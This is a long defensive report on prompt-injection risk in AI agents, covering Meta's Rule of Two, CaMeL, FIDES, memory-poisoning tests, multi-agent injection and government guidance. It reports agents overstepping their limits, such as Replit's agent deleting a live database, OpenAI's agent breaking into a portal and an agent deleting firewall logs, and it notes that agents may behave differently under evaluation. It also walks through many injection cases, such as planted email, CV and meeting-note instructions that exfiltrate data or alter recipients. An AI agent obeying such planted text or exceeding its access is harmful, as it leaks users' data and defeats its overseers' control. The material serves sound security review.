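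A defence needs retesting when the model changes, even if the defence stays the same. In the tests by Dhouib and colleagues, Spotlighting reduced attack success on Qwen3.8-27B from 5.8% to 0.9% but gave no protection on Gemma. A company that switched models could therefore lose its protection without changing its prompt. The retest should include every attack that succeeded before, to check the fixes, and give testers time to develop new ones, because a system that blocks all the old attacks may still be vulnerable to different ones.

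## Meta's Rule of Two for combining capabilities

No defence reliably stops an agent from following planted instructions, so a reviewer also has to assess whether a hijacked agent could do serious harm. That depends largely on which capabilities the agent combines.

### The lethal trifecta and Meta's wider version

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. A single tool can supply all three. GitHub's MCP server, for example, could read public issues that anyone can write, access private repositories, and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed the private data. Willison distrusts products that claim to filter out attacks, and advises people who connect tools themselves to avoid the combination.

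Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this idea. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta wants an agent to have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **Untrusted input:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **Sensitive access:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **Outside effects:** it can change state or communicate externally.

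Changing state means altering something, for example by deleting a file or approving a payment. Willison's version covers only communication that could carry stolen data out. Meta's rule also covers state changes, so it applies to sabotage and fraud as well. Suppose an assistant reads strangers' emails and the user's private messages, and can delete messages but not send them. It avoids the lethal trifecta but breaks the Rule of Two.

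An agent may spread its work over several sessions, each with a fresh context. If it needs all three properties in one session, Meta says it must not operate autonomously and must at least be supervised, through human approval "or another reliable means of validation".

Meta also lets an agent switch combinations during a session. In its example, an agent first uses the internet without access to internal systems, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it gains that access. Meta mentions only communication, but the agent would also have to lose any tool that changes state, because the web pages it read are still in its context.

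### An email assistant with each property removed

Meta's main example is an assistant that reads new mail from anyone, searches the user's inbox and sends replies. It has all three properties, so instructions in a spam email can lead it to collect private messages and forward them to the attacker.

| Property removed | How | Why the attack fails | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | Process mail only from trusted senders | The instructions never reach the model | Help with mail from anyone new |
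| Sensitive access | Run in a test environment with no real data | The assistant finds nothing worth stealing | Help with real mail, which is the assistant's purpose |
| Outside effects | Send only to trusted recipients, or after the user has checked the draft | The messages never reach the attacker | Unattended replies to new people |

Restricting who can email the agent leaves some risk, because a colleague can forward a stranger's message or have their account taken over. Removing access to sensitive data makes little sense for email, since new mail is private.

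Limiting the assistant's outside effects probably inconveniences the user least. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, also considers outgoing channels the easiest to cut, but a reviewer has to find all of them. In EchoLeak the data left through an image, and Copilot Cowork leaked files through messages to the user's own account, which any list of trusted recipients would include. The assistant must also be unable to delete messages or mark them as read without asking first, because a stranger could otherwise make it hide an urgent email.

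Meta's designs often restrict a property without removing it. The travel assistant in its example can still make bookings once the user confirms them and can open web addresses from trusted sources. A reviewer should count a property as removed only if ordinary software enforces the restriction and someone has tested it.

### Dropping to the author's privileges

David C passes on a simpler rule, under which a model that reads someone's text drops to that person's privileges, regardless of how many of the Rule of Two's properties the agent has. If the context contains text from several people, then on a strict reading the model can do only what all of them are allowed to do.

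The two rules can give opposite answers.

| What the agent does | Rule of Two | Author's privileges |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a stranger's email and searches the user's inbox, but can't send or change anything | Allowed | Forbidden, because the stranger may not search the inbox |
| Reads a trusted trainee's email, then looks up salaries and changes the payroll | Allowed, because the input is trusted | Forbidden, because the trainee may not do either |
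| Reads an applicant's email and moves her own interview to another free time | Needs supervision | Allowed, if applicants may do this themselves |

The privilege rule is safer for the stranger's email, because it still protects the inbox if the reviewer has overlooked an outgoing channel. It is more permissive for the interview, but only if software restricts the tool to that applicant's record. Its drawback is that the software has to track who wrote each piece of text, and agents often lose this information when they summarise or store the text.

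Meta's rule takes its name from an older rule for browser code. According to Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, Chrome's security team generally won't approve a feature that combines untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Programmers can often comply by using a safer language. If the language model is the unsafe part of an agent, its developers don't have that option and would have to give up either untrusted input or high privilege. Applied this way, Chromium's rule is closer to David C's than to Meta's.

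### Harm with only two properties

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, called the Rule of Two the best practical advice available, but objected to a diagram that labelled untrusted input combined with outside effects as "safe", because an agent can do damage without holding any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that sensitive access covers any system that matters to the user's security, so an agent without it could change things only somewhere like a sandbox. Meta then replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

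Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but the result then depends on what the reviewer considers sensitive. A reviewer might have recorded no sensitive access for Cline's triage agent because its GitHub credential couldn't change the code, and missed the sensitive cache that the agent shared with the release process.

An agent with untrusted input and sensitive access can still mislead its user. Meta considers misinformation in an agent's answer one of the less serious results of prompt injection. For a hiring agent, it could be the most serious, since a false assessment can lead an employer to reject a qualified applicant.

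An agent with sensitive access and the ability to act externally can do harm without an attacker, as Replit's agent did when it deleted a live database. Meta says its rule is not sufficient against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and supplements least privilege rather than replacing it. It also warns that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for example if a user blindly confirms a warning.

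### Sessions joined by memory

Meta counts properties separately for each session, but persistent memory carries text from one session to the next. *ZoneClaw* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that exploit this on OpenClaw. In one scenario, an email that the agent reads in one session makes it add the attacker as a recipient of an ordinary email in the next. A reviewer checking each session separately could have approved both, because the agent read the outside text in one and sent the email in the other. Across four scenarios and four models, such attacks succeeded in 372 of 480 trials.

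The team's defence separates the properties over the agent's whole lifetime. One process reads outside content and can save it only to a low-trust part of memory. Another carries out tasks using only trusted memory. A gatekeeper moves a saved claim into trusted memory only after checking it against trusted entries. With this defence, attacks succeeded in 6 of the 480 trials, and the agent still completed the user's task in 458. Attackers who adapted to the defence failed in all 30 of their trials, but with so few trials, their true success rate could still be nearly 10%.

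Private data can pass between sessions in the same way. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes a test in which an agent stored a confidential revenue forecast and retrieved it three days later while drafting a report. A reviewer who checked only the tools available in the later session would have missed the stored forecast.

The Rule of Two can cover these cases if reviewers count saving a memory as changing state, and recalling one that came from an outside source as processing untrusted input. They also have to count any private data in the memory as access to private data. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also calls for enforced source labels, like those Motwani tested.

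### Properties shared between agents

A company might have an email agent that reads strangers' messages, a records agent that opens confidential files and a messaging agent that writes to customers. Each could pass the Rule of Two by itself. But if they share a folder, a stranger's instructions can reach the records agent, and confidential files can reach the messaging agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a more direct route, in which one agent persuades another to do something that only the second has permission to do.

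Dangerous combinations are easy to miss when components are approved separately. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) presents a formal model in which none of four components could cause a violation alone, but two of the six possible pairs could, as could any three together. Each dangerous pair needed approval from two different offices, so an office that reviewed only its own component would have found nothing wrong.

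The same problem affects add-on skills for a single agent. Li, Fu and colleagues examined 13,598 skills that a public marketplace had individually rated clean (*Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis*, 2026). They found 612 dangerous combinations. On average, 79.2% of these were exploitable across nine pairings of agent software and model. In one combination, the agent reads a stranger's public comment while using a skill for inspecting code projects, and the comment leads it to install and run the stranger's program with another skill.

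Reviewers therefore have to apply the rule to everything that untrusted text can reach, including other agents and shared files. Applying it crudely would block a lot of legitimate work. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan et al., 2026) tested a simple lock that restricted an agent once it had read untrusted text, and the lock rejected 10 of 12 harmless programming workflows. The paper's own system, which tracks the origin and sensitivity of each file, rejected none of the 12 and stopped all 12 attack sequences. The sample is small, so the system could still reject over 20% of harmless workflows in wider use.

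An organisation can't apply the rule to agents that other organisations run. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) point out in *Guardrails Between Agents* that the rule limits a session the agent's owner controls, so it doesn't protect others if the owner is the attacker. They favour checks by everyone who receives an agent's actions, using a protocol that two of the three authors designed.

### Assistants that need all three

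Many assistants would be much less useful without one of the properties. Meta concedes that some highly sought-after uses will be hard to fit within the rule, such as background work where asking for approval is disruptive or ineffective. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that banning the full combination may suit higher-risk uses, but it warns that restricting an agent can make it less usable and leaves deployers to weigh that loss against the added security.

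Security rules can greatly reduce the number of harmless tasks an agent completes. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested two sets of rules other than the Rule of Two on AgentDojo. With only its built-in defence, the agent completed 83.7% of harmless tasks. This fell to 62.5% when software checked individual actions against the origin of their data, and to 33.2% under a stricter policy that tracked trust and confidentiality through everything the agent handled. The Rule of Two might reduce task completion by more or less than either, depending on which property a company restricts.

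OpenAI leaves the choice to users through Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which it began rolling out widely in June 2026. The mode limits outgoing requests that could carry private data, but planted instructions can still distort an answer. Willison reports that OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, recommends the mode to people at elevated risk and acknowledges that it reduces what ChatGPT can do.

An agent with all three properties needs reliable supervision, and people may not be able to provide it. In a study for Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers each received one request to approve a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused. Claude Code's auto mode, which spares users most approval requests, would have blocked 89% of the commands. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, made 720 injection attempts against Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded.

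These results make auto mode look much better than routine approval by a person. But an 11% miss rate for dangerous commands is too high if a single missed command could cause irreversible damage. The 720 attempts also covered only 72 scenarios. If attempts in the same scenario tend to have the same outcome, as many as 4% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable. Willison wants more independent confirmation and doubts that auto mode could stop an attack hidden in a software package.

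Another option is a design such as CaMeL, which keeps all three properties but restricts how untrusted text can influence the agent's actions.

### Sorting agents at the start of a review

A reviewer can apply the Rule of Two before any testing, using a list of the agent's sources, permissions, tools and shared storage. The table applies the rule to five known cases.

| Agent | Untrusted input | Sensitive access | Outside effects | All three? |
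|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot in EchoLeak | Strangers' email | Mail and files | Image requests | Yes |
| Cline's triage agent | Issue titles | Cache shared with the release process | Shell commands | Yes |
| Agent in the WhatsApp demonstration | Tool description | Chat history | Sending messages | Yes |
| Replit's agent | None known | Live database | Database commands | No |
| OpenAI's agent in the Medicare breach | Web pages | None granted | Web requests | No |

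A reviewer applying the rule would have flagged the three agents that were open to attack, provided they noticed the image requests and the shared cache. The rule misses the two cases that involved no attacker. OpenAI's agent had no sensitive access until it broke into the portal. Ayzenberg also defines sensitive systems by what matters to the agent's own user, and the portal belonged to someone else.

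An agent with all three properties should not run unsupervised after deployment. Its owner can remove a property, redesign the agent or require approval for particular actions. An agent with two or fewer goes on to the rest of the review, where its worst possible actions still need limits. Someone has to count its properties again whenever it gains a tool, a data source, a memory or a connection to another agent, since any of these could give it all three properties.

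The hiring agent reads CVs, opens confidential records, changes applicants' statuses and sends email, so it fails the Rule of Two. If software requires a recruiter to approve every email and status change, the agent can proceed to the next stage of the review. The reviewer then has to find out how often a CV can make the agent give a false assessment, which the rule does not prevent.

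## CaMeL and the separation of plans from untrusted data

An agent can combine all three of Meta's properties more safely if untrusted text never reaches the model that chooses its actions. CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) is the best-known design of this kind. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere presented it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

### Two models and an interpreter

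CaMeL develops Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an agent's work between two models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how the parts fit together.

A privileged model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, but no outside text. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python that specifies which tools to call and in what order. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. The program can call the quarantined model like a function, for example to find a date in an email. The program stores the answer in a variable, which the privileged model can refer to by name, but the model never receives its value.

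An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It labels every value with its sources (where it came from) and its readers (who may see it). When the program combines two values, the result keeps the sources of both, and only people who could read both may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs that tool's policy, a short function that examines the call and its labels and allows or denies the call. Recording where values came from is called provenance tracking, and using such labels to limit where data may go is called information-flow control.

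### A document sent to an address in meeting notes

Suppose a recruiter asks the hiring agent to send the interview plan to Priya, whose address is in Monday's meeting notes. The privileged model might write this program:

```python
notes = read_file("Monday meeting notes")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Priya's email address", notes, EmailAddress)
plan = read_file("Interview plan")
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=plan)
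```

The company's email policy allows a message if the recruiter typed the address or the recipient already has permission to read the attachment. Otherwise, the software asks the recruiter.

| Line | What happens | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The interpreter opens the notes, and no model reads them yet | Source: the notes. Readers: everyone at the meeting |
| 2 | The quarantined model reads the notes and returns an address, and the interpreter checks that it has the form of an email address | Source: the notes, through the quarantined model. Readers: everyone at the meeting |
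| 3 | The interpreter opens the plan | Source: a company file. Readers: the recruiter, Priya and Tom |
| 4 | The policy finds that the address came from the notes, but that Priya may read the plan, so the interpreter sends the email | None needed |

Now suppose someone has altered the notes.

| Alteration | Result |
|---|---|
| An added instruction to email every CV to a stranger | The quarantined model may try to obey but can't send anything, and no line of the program opens the CVs |
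| An outsider's address in place of Priya's | The outsider may not read the plan, so the software asks the recruiter |
| Tom's address in place of Priya's | The policy allows the email, and the plan goes to the wrong colleague |

Without the policy, the program would run exactly as written and send the plan to the attacker. Separating the models protects the choice of actions, but an attacker can still supply false data for an action the user wanted.

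### What CaMeL guarantees

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, define the main guarantee as control-flow integrity, which means the agent can make only the tool calls set out in a program based on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data can determine which of the program's branches runs, but can't add a new one. Every tool call must also satisfy any policies the company has written.

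Both guarantees hold even if an attacker completely controls the quarantined model. They do rest on several assumptions:

- The user's request is trustworthy. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, point out that a user may paste in malicious text by accident.
- The tool descriptions are trustworthy. A server that changed its description, as in the WhatsApp demonstration, would reach the privileged model directly.
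- The labels and policies are correct. If the plan's sharing settings wrongly include an outsider, the policy will allow the leak.
- The interpreter never loses a label.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that the last assumption doesn't always hold. Suppose a program sets a variable to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if a bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the change and the variable keeps its public label, although its value now reveals something about the balance. An attacker who controls only documents can't write such a program and would have to wait for the privileged model to produce one. Another flaw, which seems more likely to matter in practice, is that inserting an untrusted value into longer text can make the result count as trusted. CaMeL also has no mathematical proof that its tracking is sound, and its developers call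 formalising CaMeL a crucial direction for further work.

### What can still go wrong

False data can do harm in any field that the policy doesn't restrict. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, the user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to a manager. An outsider's calendar entry can't change the recipient, but it can change the text of the email. The manager may then act on a false message that appears to come from the user.

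Attackers can also influence which of the program's branches runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. These agents need much longer plans, averaging about 40 branches instead of four, because the privileged model writes the plan without access to the screen and has to cover every pop-up and error. An advert made to look like a cookie notice could lead the agent to click through to the attacker's site, using a branch already in the plan. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models without this protection.

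Some requests defeat the separation. Garby and colleagues describe a banking task that requires the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program that could carry out any request in the file, with an instruction for each tool. With policies switched off, an attacker who controlled the file could control the agent.

CaMeL doesn't prevent the quarantined model from making a false assessment. For example, text in a CV can cause the model to report a missing qualification as present without changing the program or violating a policy.

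### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, the benchmark on which Dhouib and colleagues tested RAISED, has 97 harmless tasks in four areas and 35 attackers' goals. Testers pair tasks with goals, and recent versions have 949 pairs. In the latest version of the CaMeL paper, from June 2025, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

Garby and colleagues explain the two attacks that succeeded in the paper's evaluation. In one, the user had asked the agent to make the payment described in a document, and the attacker had changed the document. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, including the attacker's sentence, and AgentDojo counted this as a successful attack.

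*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that with GPT-4o, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median task.

Later tests by other researchers confirm the security but show a much larger loss of usefulness.

| Test | Harmless tasks completed with CaMeL | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Garby and colleagues: GPT-5.2, banking only, policies off | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
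| Garby and colleagues: GPT-5.2, banking only, policies on | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| *SecureClaw* (2026): all four areas | 29.9% | 0 of 629 |
| *AgentSys* (2026): GPT-4o-mini | 30.0% | 0% |
| Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*: average of 15 open-weight models | 24.9% | 20 of 13,935 |

The choice of model explains part of the gap. Thirteen of the 15 models that Xu and colleagues tested were small, and many had trouble writing a program that would run. One failed in 68% of its runs. Without CaMeL, the same 15 models completed 59.4% of the tasks and used 28,000 tokens per run, compared with 93,700 with it. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that stronger models lost less on a separate set of industrial tasks. CaMeL lowered task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

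Even a strong model has to write its program before it has seen the data, which caused most of the failures in the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues. For example, an ordinary agent that opens a file and finds a reference to another file can read that one too, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program allowed for this. The privileged model also needs the format of each tool's results in advance, so developers have to document it for every tool.

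Turning policies on also reduced the number of harmless runs that CaMeL completed, from 66 of 96 to 36, across the two models that Garby and colleagues tested. Successful attacks fell from 5 in 622 completed runs to none in 588. The attacks hardly tested the policies, though, so these figures are weak evidence that policies aren't worth having. In 97 of the 144 pairs of tasks and attacks, the attacker needed a tool call or file that the program would never include, so the separation of the models was usually enough to stop the attack. An attacker who knew a company's routine requests would concentrate on attacks that need only the tool calls and files already in the program, such as replacing an address in a file that the agent was going to use anyway.

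None of these results comes from attackers who adapted to CaMeL. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) leaves that test to future work. In its small trial of a related defence, adaptive attacks succeeded no more often than fixed ones (2.6% compared with 4.2%). Adaptive attackers shouldn't be able to break control-flow integrity if the interpreter is correct, but they could look for errors in the policies and labels.

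### Several CaMeL agents working together

Connecting agents that each use CaMeL can break the guarantee. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three such agents: one to coordinate the work, one to query a database of job applicants, and one to send messages. The user asked the system to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to send the same data to an outside email address.

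The database agent and the coordinator both treated the planted text as data. But the coordinator then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, whose privileged model treats every request as coming from its user. The messaging agent added the outside email to its program and sent the data.

The proposed remedy gives agents two separate channels, one for instructions and one for values from tools. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains tool data. On a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the two channels. However, no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so these attacks are too weak to show what the defence adds for the strongest models.

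### Six patterns and what each forbids

CaMeL is one of the more flexible designs in a family meant to make it impossible for untrusted input to trigger a consequential action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues divide this family into six patterns.

| Pattern | What it forbids | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector: the model chooses from fixed actions | Tool results returning to the model | Misuse a listed action, if the attacker writes the request |
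| Plan, then execute: the model fixes a list of tool calls in advance | Tool results changing which tools run | Change the content of a planned call |
| Map-reduce: a separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | One document influencing how the agent treats another | Get a false answer about the attacker's own document |
| Dual model: only a model without tools reads untrusted text | Untrusted text reaching the model with tools | Put a false value in a variable |
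| Code, then execute: the model writes a program in advance, as in CaMeL | Actions outside the program | Supply false data to the program |
| Context minimisation: the software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | The request influencing the wording of the answer | Influence the search that came before |

A fixed list of tools gives less protection if the tools are broad. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that can only find and move files. If its plan doesn't fix which files and folders to use, planted text could make it find confidential files and move them to a public drive.

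"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" suggests the map-reduce and dual-model patterns for screening CVs. A separate copy of the model could read each CV and return "met", "not met" or "unclear" for each requirement. An applicant could still get a false "met" by hiding instructions in her CV, but she could not affect a rival's assessment or make the agent send anything. This design is much simpler than CaMeL, and a recruiter can check the answers against the CV.

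### FIDES and other systems with labels

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* introduced Microsoft's FIDES, which also labels data but doesn't require a complete program in advance. The model chooses one action at a time and normally sees only the names of variables that hold untrusted text. It can open a variable if necessary, but its context then counts as untrusted, and the software blocks sensitive tools.

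Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example of how labels can prevent a leak even when there is no attacker. Alex's agent reads an email from Priya about quarterly sales and another from Marco, who isn't entitled to the figures. Alex and Priya may read the first email, and Alex and Marco may read the second. Only the readers common to both emails may see anything the agent writes from them. Since {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, the agent can't send it to Marco on its own. This cautious rule would also block a reply to Marco that didn't mention sales.

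In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES as an experimental feature to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. It has also added experimental FIDES support to GitHub's command-line assistant. A reviewer should check the defaults. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), the toolkit treats the output of any unlabelled tool as trusted and public. A developer who forgot to label the tool that opens CVs would therefore turn off the protection for text written by strangers. GitHub's tools treat content from private repositories as trusted. That would be the wrong rule for a hiring agent, because a private folder of CVs contains text written by outsiders.

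In Google's Chrome browser, a separate model checks the actions that the main model proposes. Google says the dual-model pattern and CaMeL partly inspired this design. But the checker is also a model, so a reviewer should treat it as a probabilistic control unless ordinary software enforces the same limits.

CaMeLoT, a system by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks CaMeL's program before any tool runs. It can enforce rules about the order of events, such as requiring a recruiter to approve a rejection letter before it is sent. If a plan breaks a rule, CaMeLoT shows the privileged model how the violation occurs, and the model tries again. The check simplifies loops, so it will sometimes reject a safe plan.

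The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists newer systems that also try to track how text influences a model's choices. Such tracking could allow finer rules than one that treats everything the model writes as untrusted, but the interpreter's labels are easier to check because they don't depend on an estimate of influence.

### Policies that a model writes

Writing a policy for every tool takes work, and several systems leave it to the agent's own model. Xu and colleagues tested three of these systems on the same 15 open-weight models. Attacks got through on 14 models with Progent, 13 with IPIGuard and 11 with DRIFT. The models had set the wrong limits, which ordinary software then enforced correctly. Within two families of models, the larger ones allowed more attacks under Progent and IPIGuard, so a stronger model isn't necessarily safer.

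CapLite, the researchers' own system, uses fixed rules instead. Before sending, paying or deleting anything, it checks that the recipient, amount or object appears in the user's request. None of 13,935 attacks succeeded, and CapLite used fewer tokens than an undefended agent. But it completed only 28.1% of harmless tasks, partly because small models often left a necessary action out of the plan. In the meeting-notes example, CapLite would always ask the recruiter to confirm Priya's address because the request doesn't contain it, which is probably the right behaviour for a confidential document.

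### Counting approvals as well as completed tasks

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that the usual comparison, based on how many tasks an agent completes in a test, is unfair to designs like CaMeL. An undefended agent completes more tasks, but a careful company would make a person approve each of its consequential actions. An agent with labels needs approval only when an action would break a policy.

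They therefore measure the share of tasks an agent completes with at most k human approvals per task. Suppose that out of ten tasks, an agent completes six without approval, two with one approval and one with five, and fails the last. Its score is 60% for k = 0, 80% for k = 1 and 90% for k = 5. A company can choose the value of k that its staff can handle.

Prudentia is an agent that takes the policies into account when it plans. On AgentDojo, FIDES needed up to 1.9 times as many approvals as Prudentia. Prudentia can also ask the user to approve a piece of text instead of each action that follows from it. If a colleague's email lists ten jobs, the user approves the email once instead of ten separate actions.

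This saves time but makes a lot depend on one decision. Garby and colleagues built an agent whose program can declare in advance that it will trust a particular file. Only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both on a task that required making whatever payment a file specified. When the agent couldn't trust files, it resisted those attacks too, but it couldn't do the task.

### When a review should demand such a design

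A reviewer should require enforced separation of plans from untrusted data when untrusted text could lead to a severe or irreversible action that neither a narrower tool nor reliable approval can prevent. CaMeL suits such a case only if the user's request determines the steps. The hiring agent's tasks differ in this respect.

| Task | Does the request determine the steps? | Suitable design |
|---|---|---|
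| Invite a named applicant to an interview | Yes | Action selector with a fixed template |
| Compare 300 CVs with a job description | Yes | Map-reduce, with a recruiter making the decisions |
| Send confidential files to addresses found in other files | Yes | CaMeL or FIDES, with policies on |
| Do whatever an applicant's email asks | No | Approval of every consequential action, or refusal |

Simpler patterns should come first, because they cost less and have fewer policies to get wrong. If the worst outcome is a misleading answer, CaMeL adds little, and the money is better spent on checking answers. If an agent completes only a third of its tasks under strict policies, staff may also go back to a less secure tool, so the company has to test harmless tasks with the policies switched on.

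### Evidence that the separation is real

A reviewer should ask for the results of specific tests, because a diagram with two models doesn't show that the software enforces anything. Peters-Gill's and Foerster's teams both ran their experiments without policies, which is reasonable for research, but a product could easily go live the same way.

| What the supplier claims | How to test it |
|---|---|
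| The privileged model never sees untrusted text | Plant an unusual phrase in every outside source, including error messages and memories, then search for it in everything that model received |
| The agent follows its plan | Save each plan before the first tool call and have separate software compare it with the calls the agent made |
| Labels survive | Follow one untrusted value through a summary, a longer sentence, a saved memory, a retry and another agent |
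| Every tool has a label and a policy | Add a tool without either and confirm that the software refuses to run it |
| The policies block harmful calls | Give the interpreter a hostile program directly, as if an attacker had taken over the privileged model |
| The policies allow ordinary work | Run harmless tasks and record both completions and approvals |

Xu and colleagues ran this kind of check on CapLite. Separate software worked out from the logs what each request had allowed and compared it with every call the agent made. It found no violations in 25,452 runs. A company could run the same comparison continuously after launch, which would also show whether an update had switched off the enforcement.

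These tests should include attacks that need only the tools already in the plan. For the meeting-notes task, testers would replace Priya's address with an outsider's and then with Tom's. The software should stop the email to the outsider. The email to Tom will go through unless the company tightens its policy, so the system's owner has to decide before launch whether to accept that error or have the recruiter confirm every address that came from a file.

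## Government guidance and the OWASP verification standard

A company can take some of its requirements from two sets published in 2026, which cover most of the controls in the cases above. The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies published guidance on agents, and OWASP published a list of testable requirements. The agencies' guidance covers which tasks to give an agent as well as how to protect it. OWASP's standard covers only technical controls, so a company that meets every requirement in it would still have to decide whether to launch.

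### Five kinds of risk

The agencies sort the risks of agents into five categories and illustrate them with invented examples.

| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs, or someone steals its identity | A calendar bot can read everyone's meetings |
| Design and configuration | Components are unvetted, environments are poorly separated, or permissions are out of date | A support agent relies on an old authorisation after an attacker takes over its scheduling component, and the attacker moves on to the agents that handle refunds |
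| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, or obeys an attacker | An update agent deletes the firewall logs because a user asked it to |
| Structural | Connected agents and tools spread each other's failures | Agents keep handing a vague task to one another until the system runs short of resources, then accept invented results as true |
| Accountability | Nobody can establish why an agent acted | Several agents approve a wrong payment, and their separate logs don't show where the error began |

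The categories overlap, so they work better as a checklist than as a way to classify incidents. Replit's deleted database involved both excessive privilege and unintended behaviour. Accountability is easy to neglect because a missing record does no damage until something else goes wrong. The agencies point out that an agent can act differently on two identical prompts, so an investigator can't count on reproducing a bad decision by rerunning the request.

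### The procurement agent

In the six agencies' main example of privilege risk, an organisation uses an agent to approve purchases and correspond with suppliers. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to send carefully worded requests. The agent then changes contracts and approves payments on the attacker's behalf. The table matches each of the organisation's mistakes with a control the agencies recommend elsewhere in the guidance.

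| The organisation's mistake | How it helped the attacker | Recommended control |
|---|---|---|
| It gave one agent broad access to finance, email and contracts | A single agent could carry out the whole fraud | Separate agents for separate functions, with minimum access |
| It checked permissions only at deployment | Nobody reconsidered the access | A check on every request |
| It let other agents trust this one's output | They would act on a false approval | Strict controls on handoffs between agents |
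| It connected a tool that seemed low-risk | The tool became a way to reach the agent | An allow-list of tools and versions, rechecked regularly |
| It let the agent make payments unsupervised | The payments went through | Human approval of high-impact actions |
| It relied on logs that recorded a trusted agent | The entries looked normal | Independent monitoring and alerts for unusual behaviour |

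The check on each request has to cover who started it as well as the agent's identity, because a scheduling or document tool has no authority to pay anyone. The agent itself was entitled to approve payments, so a check on its identity alone would have allowed each one.

A human approver would probably have stopped the fraud if they had seen the supplier's bank account beside the one in a register the agent couldn't edit. The agencies suggest that several agents could jointly approve moderately important actions, with a person also approving when the stakes are high. But agreement between agents is weak evidence if they have all read the same altered contract, and the agencies warn that a compromised agent can exploit consensus mechanisms. A company should therefore require a person's approval for all but the smallest payments.

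### From design to operation

At the design stage, the agencies want developers to give each agent its own cryptographic identity and keep a register of approved agents. Other systems should refuse any agent or key that isn't in the register. Developers should also limit how far an agent may depart from its planned steps and decide where a person can interrupt it. The agencies insist that designers or operators, never the agent, choose which actions need approval.

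During development, testers should vary the agent's tools, how much autonomy it has and whether other agents are present. They should also run the same prompt several times, since one run may not show the worst behaviour.

Before deployment, the organisation should work out how someone might attack the agent, write down who is legally accountable for it and rehearse responding to a compromise. The agent should stop when a case is uncertain and refer it to a person. It should run in an isolated environment and have no write access to its logs.

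Once the agent is live, staff should monitor its internal steps as well as its inputs and outputs, and compare what it said it would do with what it did. A person should approve any request to delete logs. Agents should use credentials issued specifically for each high-impact action, and prove their identity again before each privileged call.

Some of this advice is burdensome to follow. The agencies acknowledge that full logs of an agent's work are large and repetitive, which makes it hard to find anything in them. Other recommendations are hard to check. An organisation can always say that it has "robust input validation" or is building AI literacy, and an assessor would have no agreed test to show otherwise.

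### The dispute over low-risk use

The agencies' strictest advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, because they doubt that anyone can yet show an agent is safe enough for more. Agents may behave differently during an evaluation, tests reproduce only some of the conditions of real use, and rules written for human staff don't always work for software. The agencies say these gaps in testing can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". They advise putting containment ahead of efficiency until practices, tests and standards mature.

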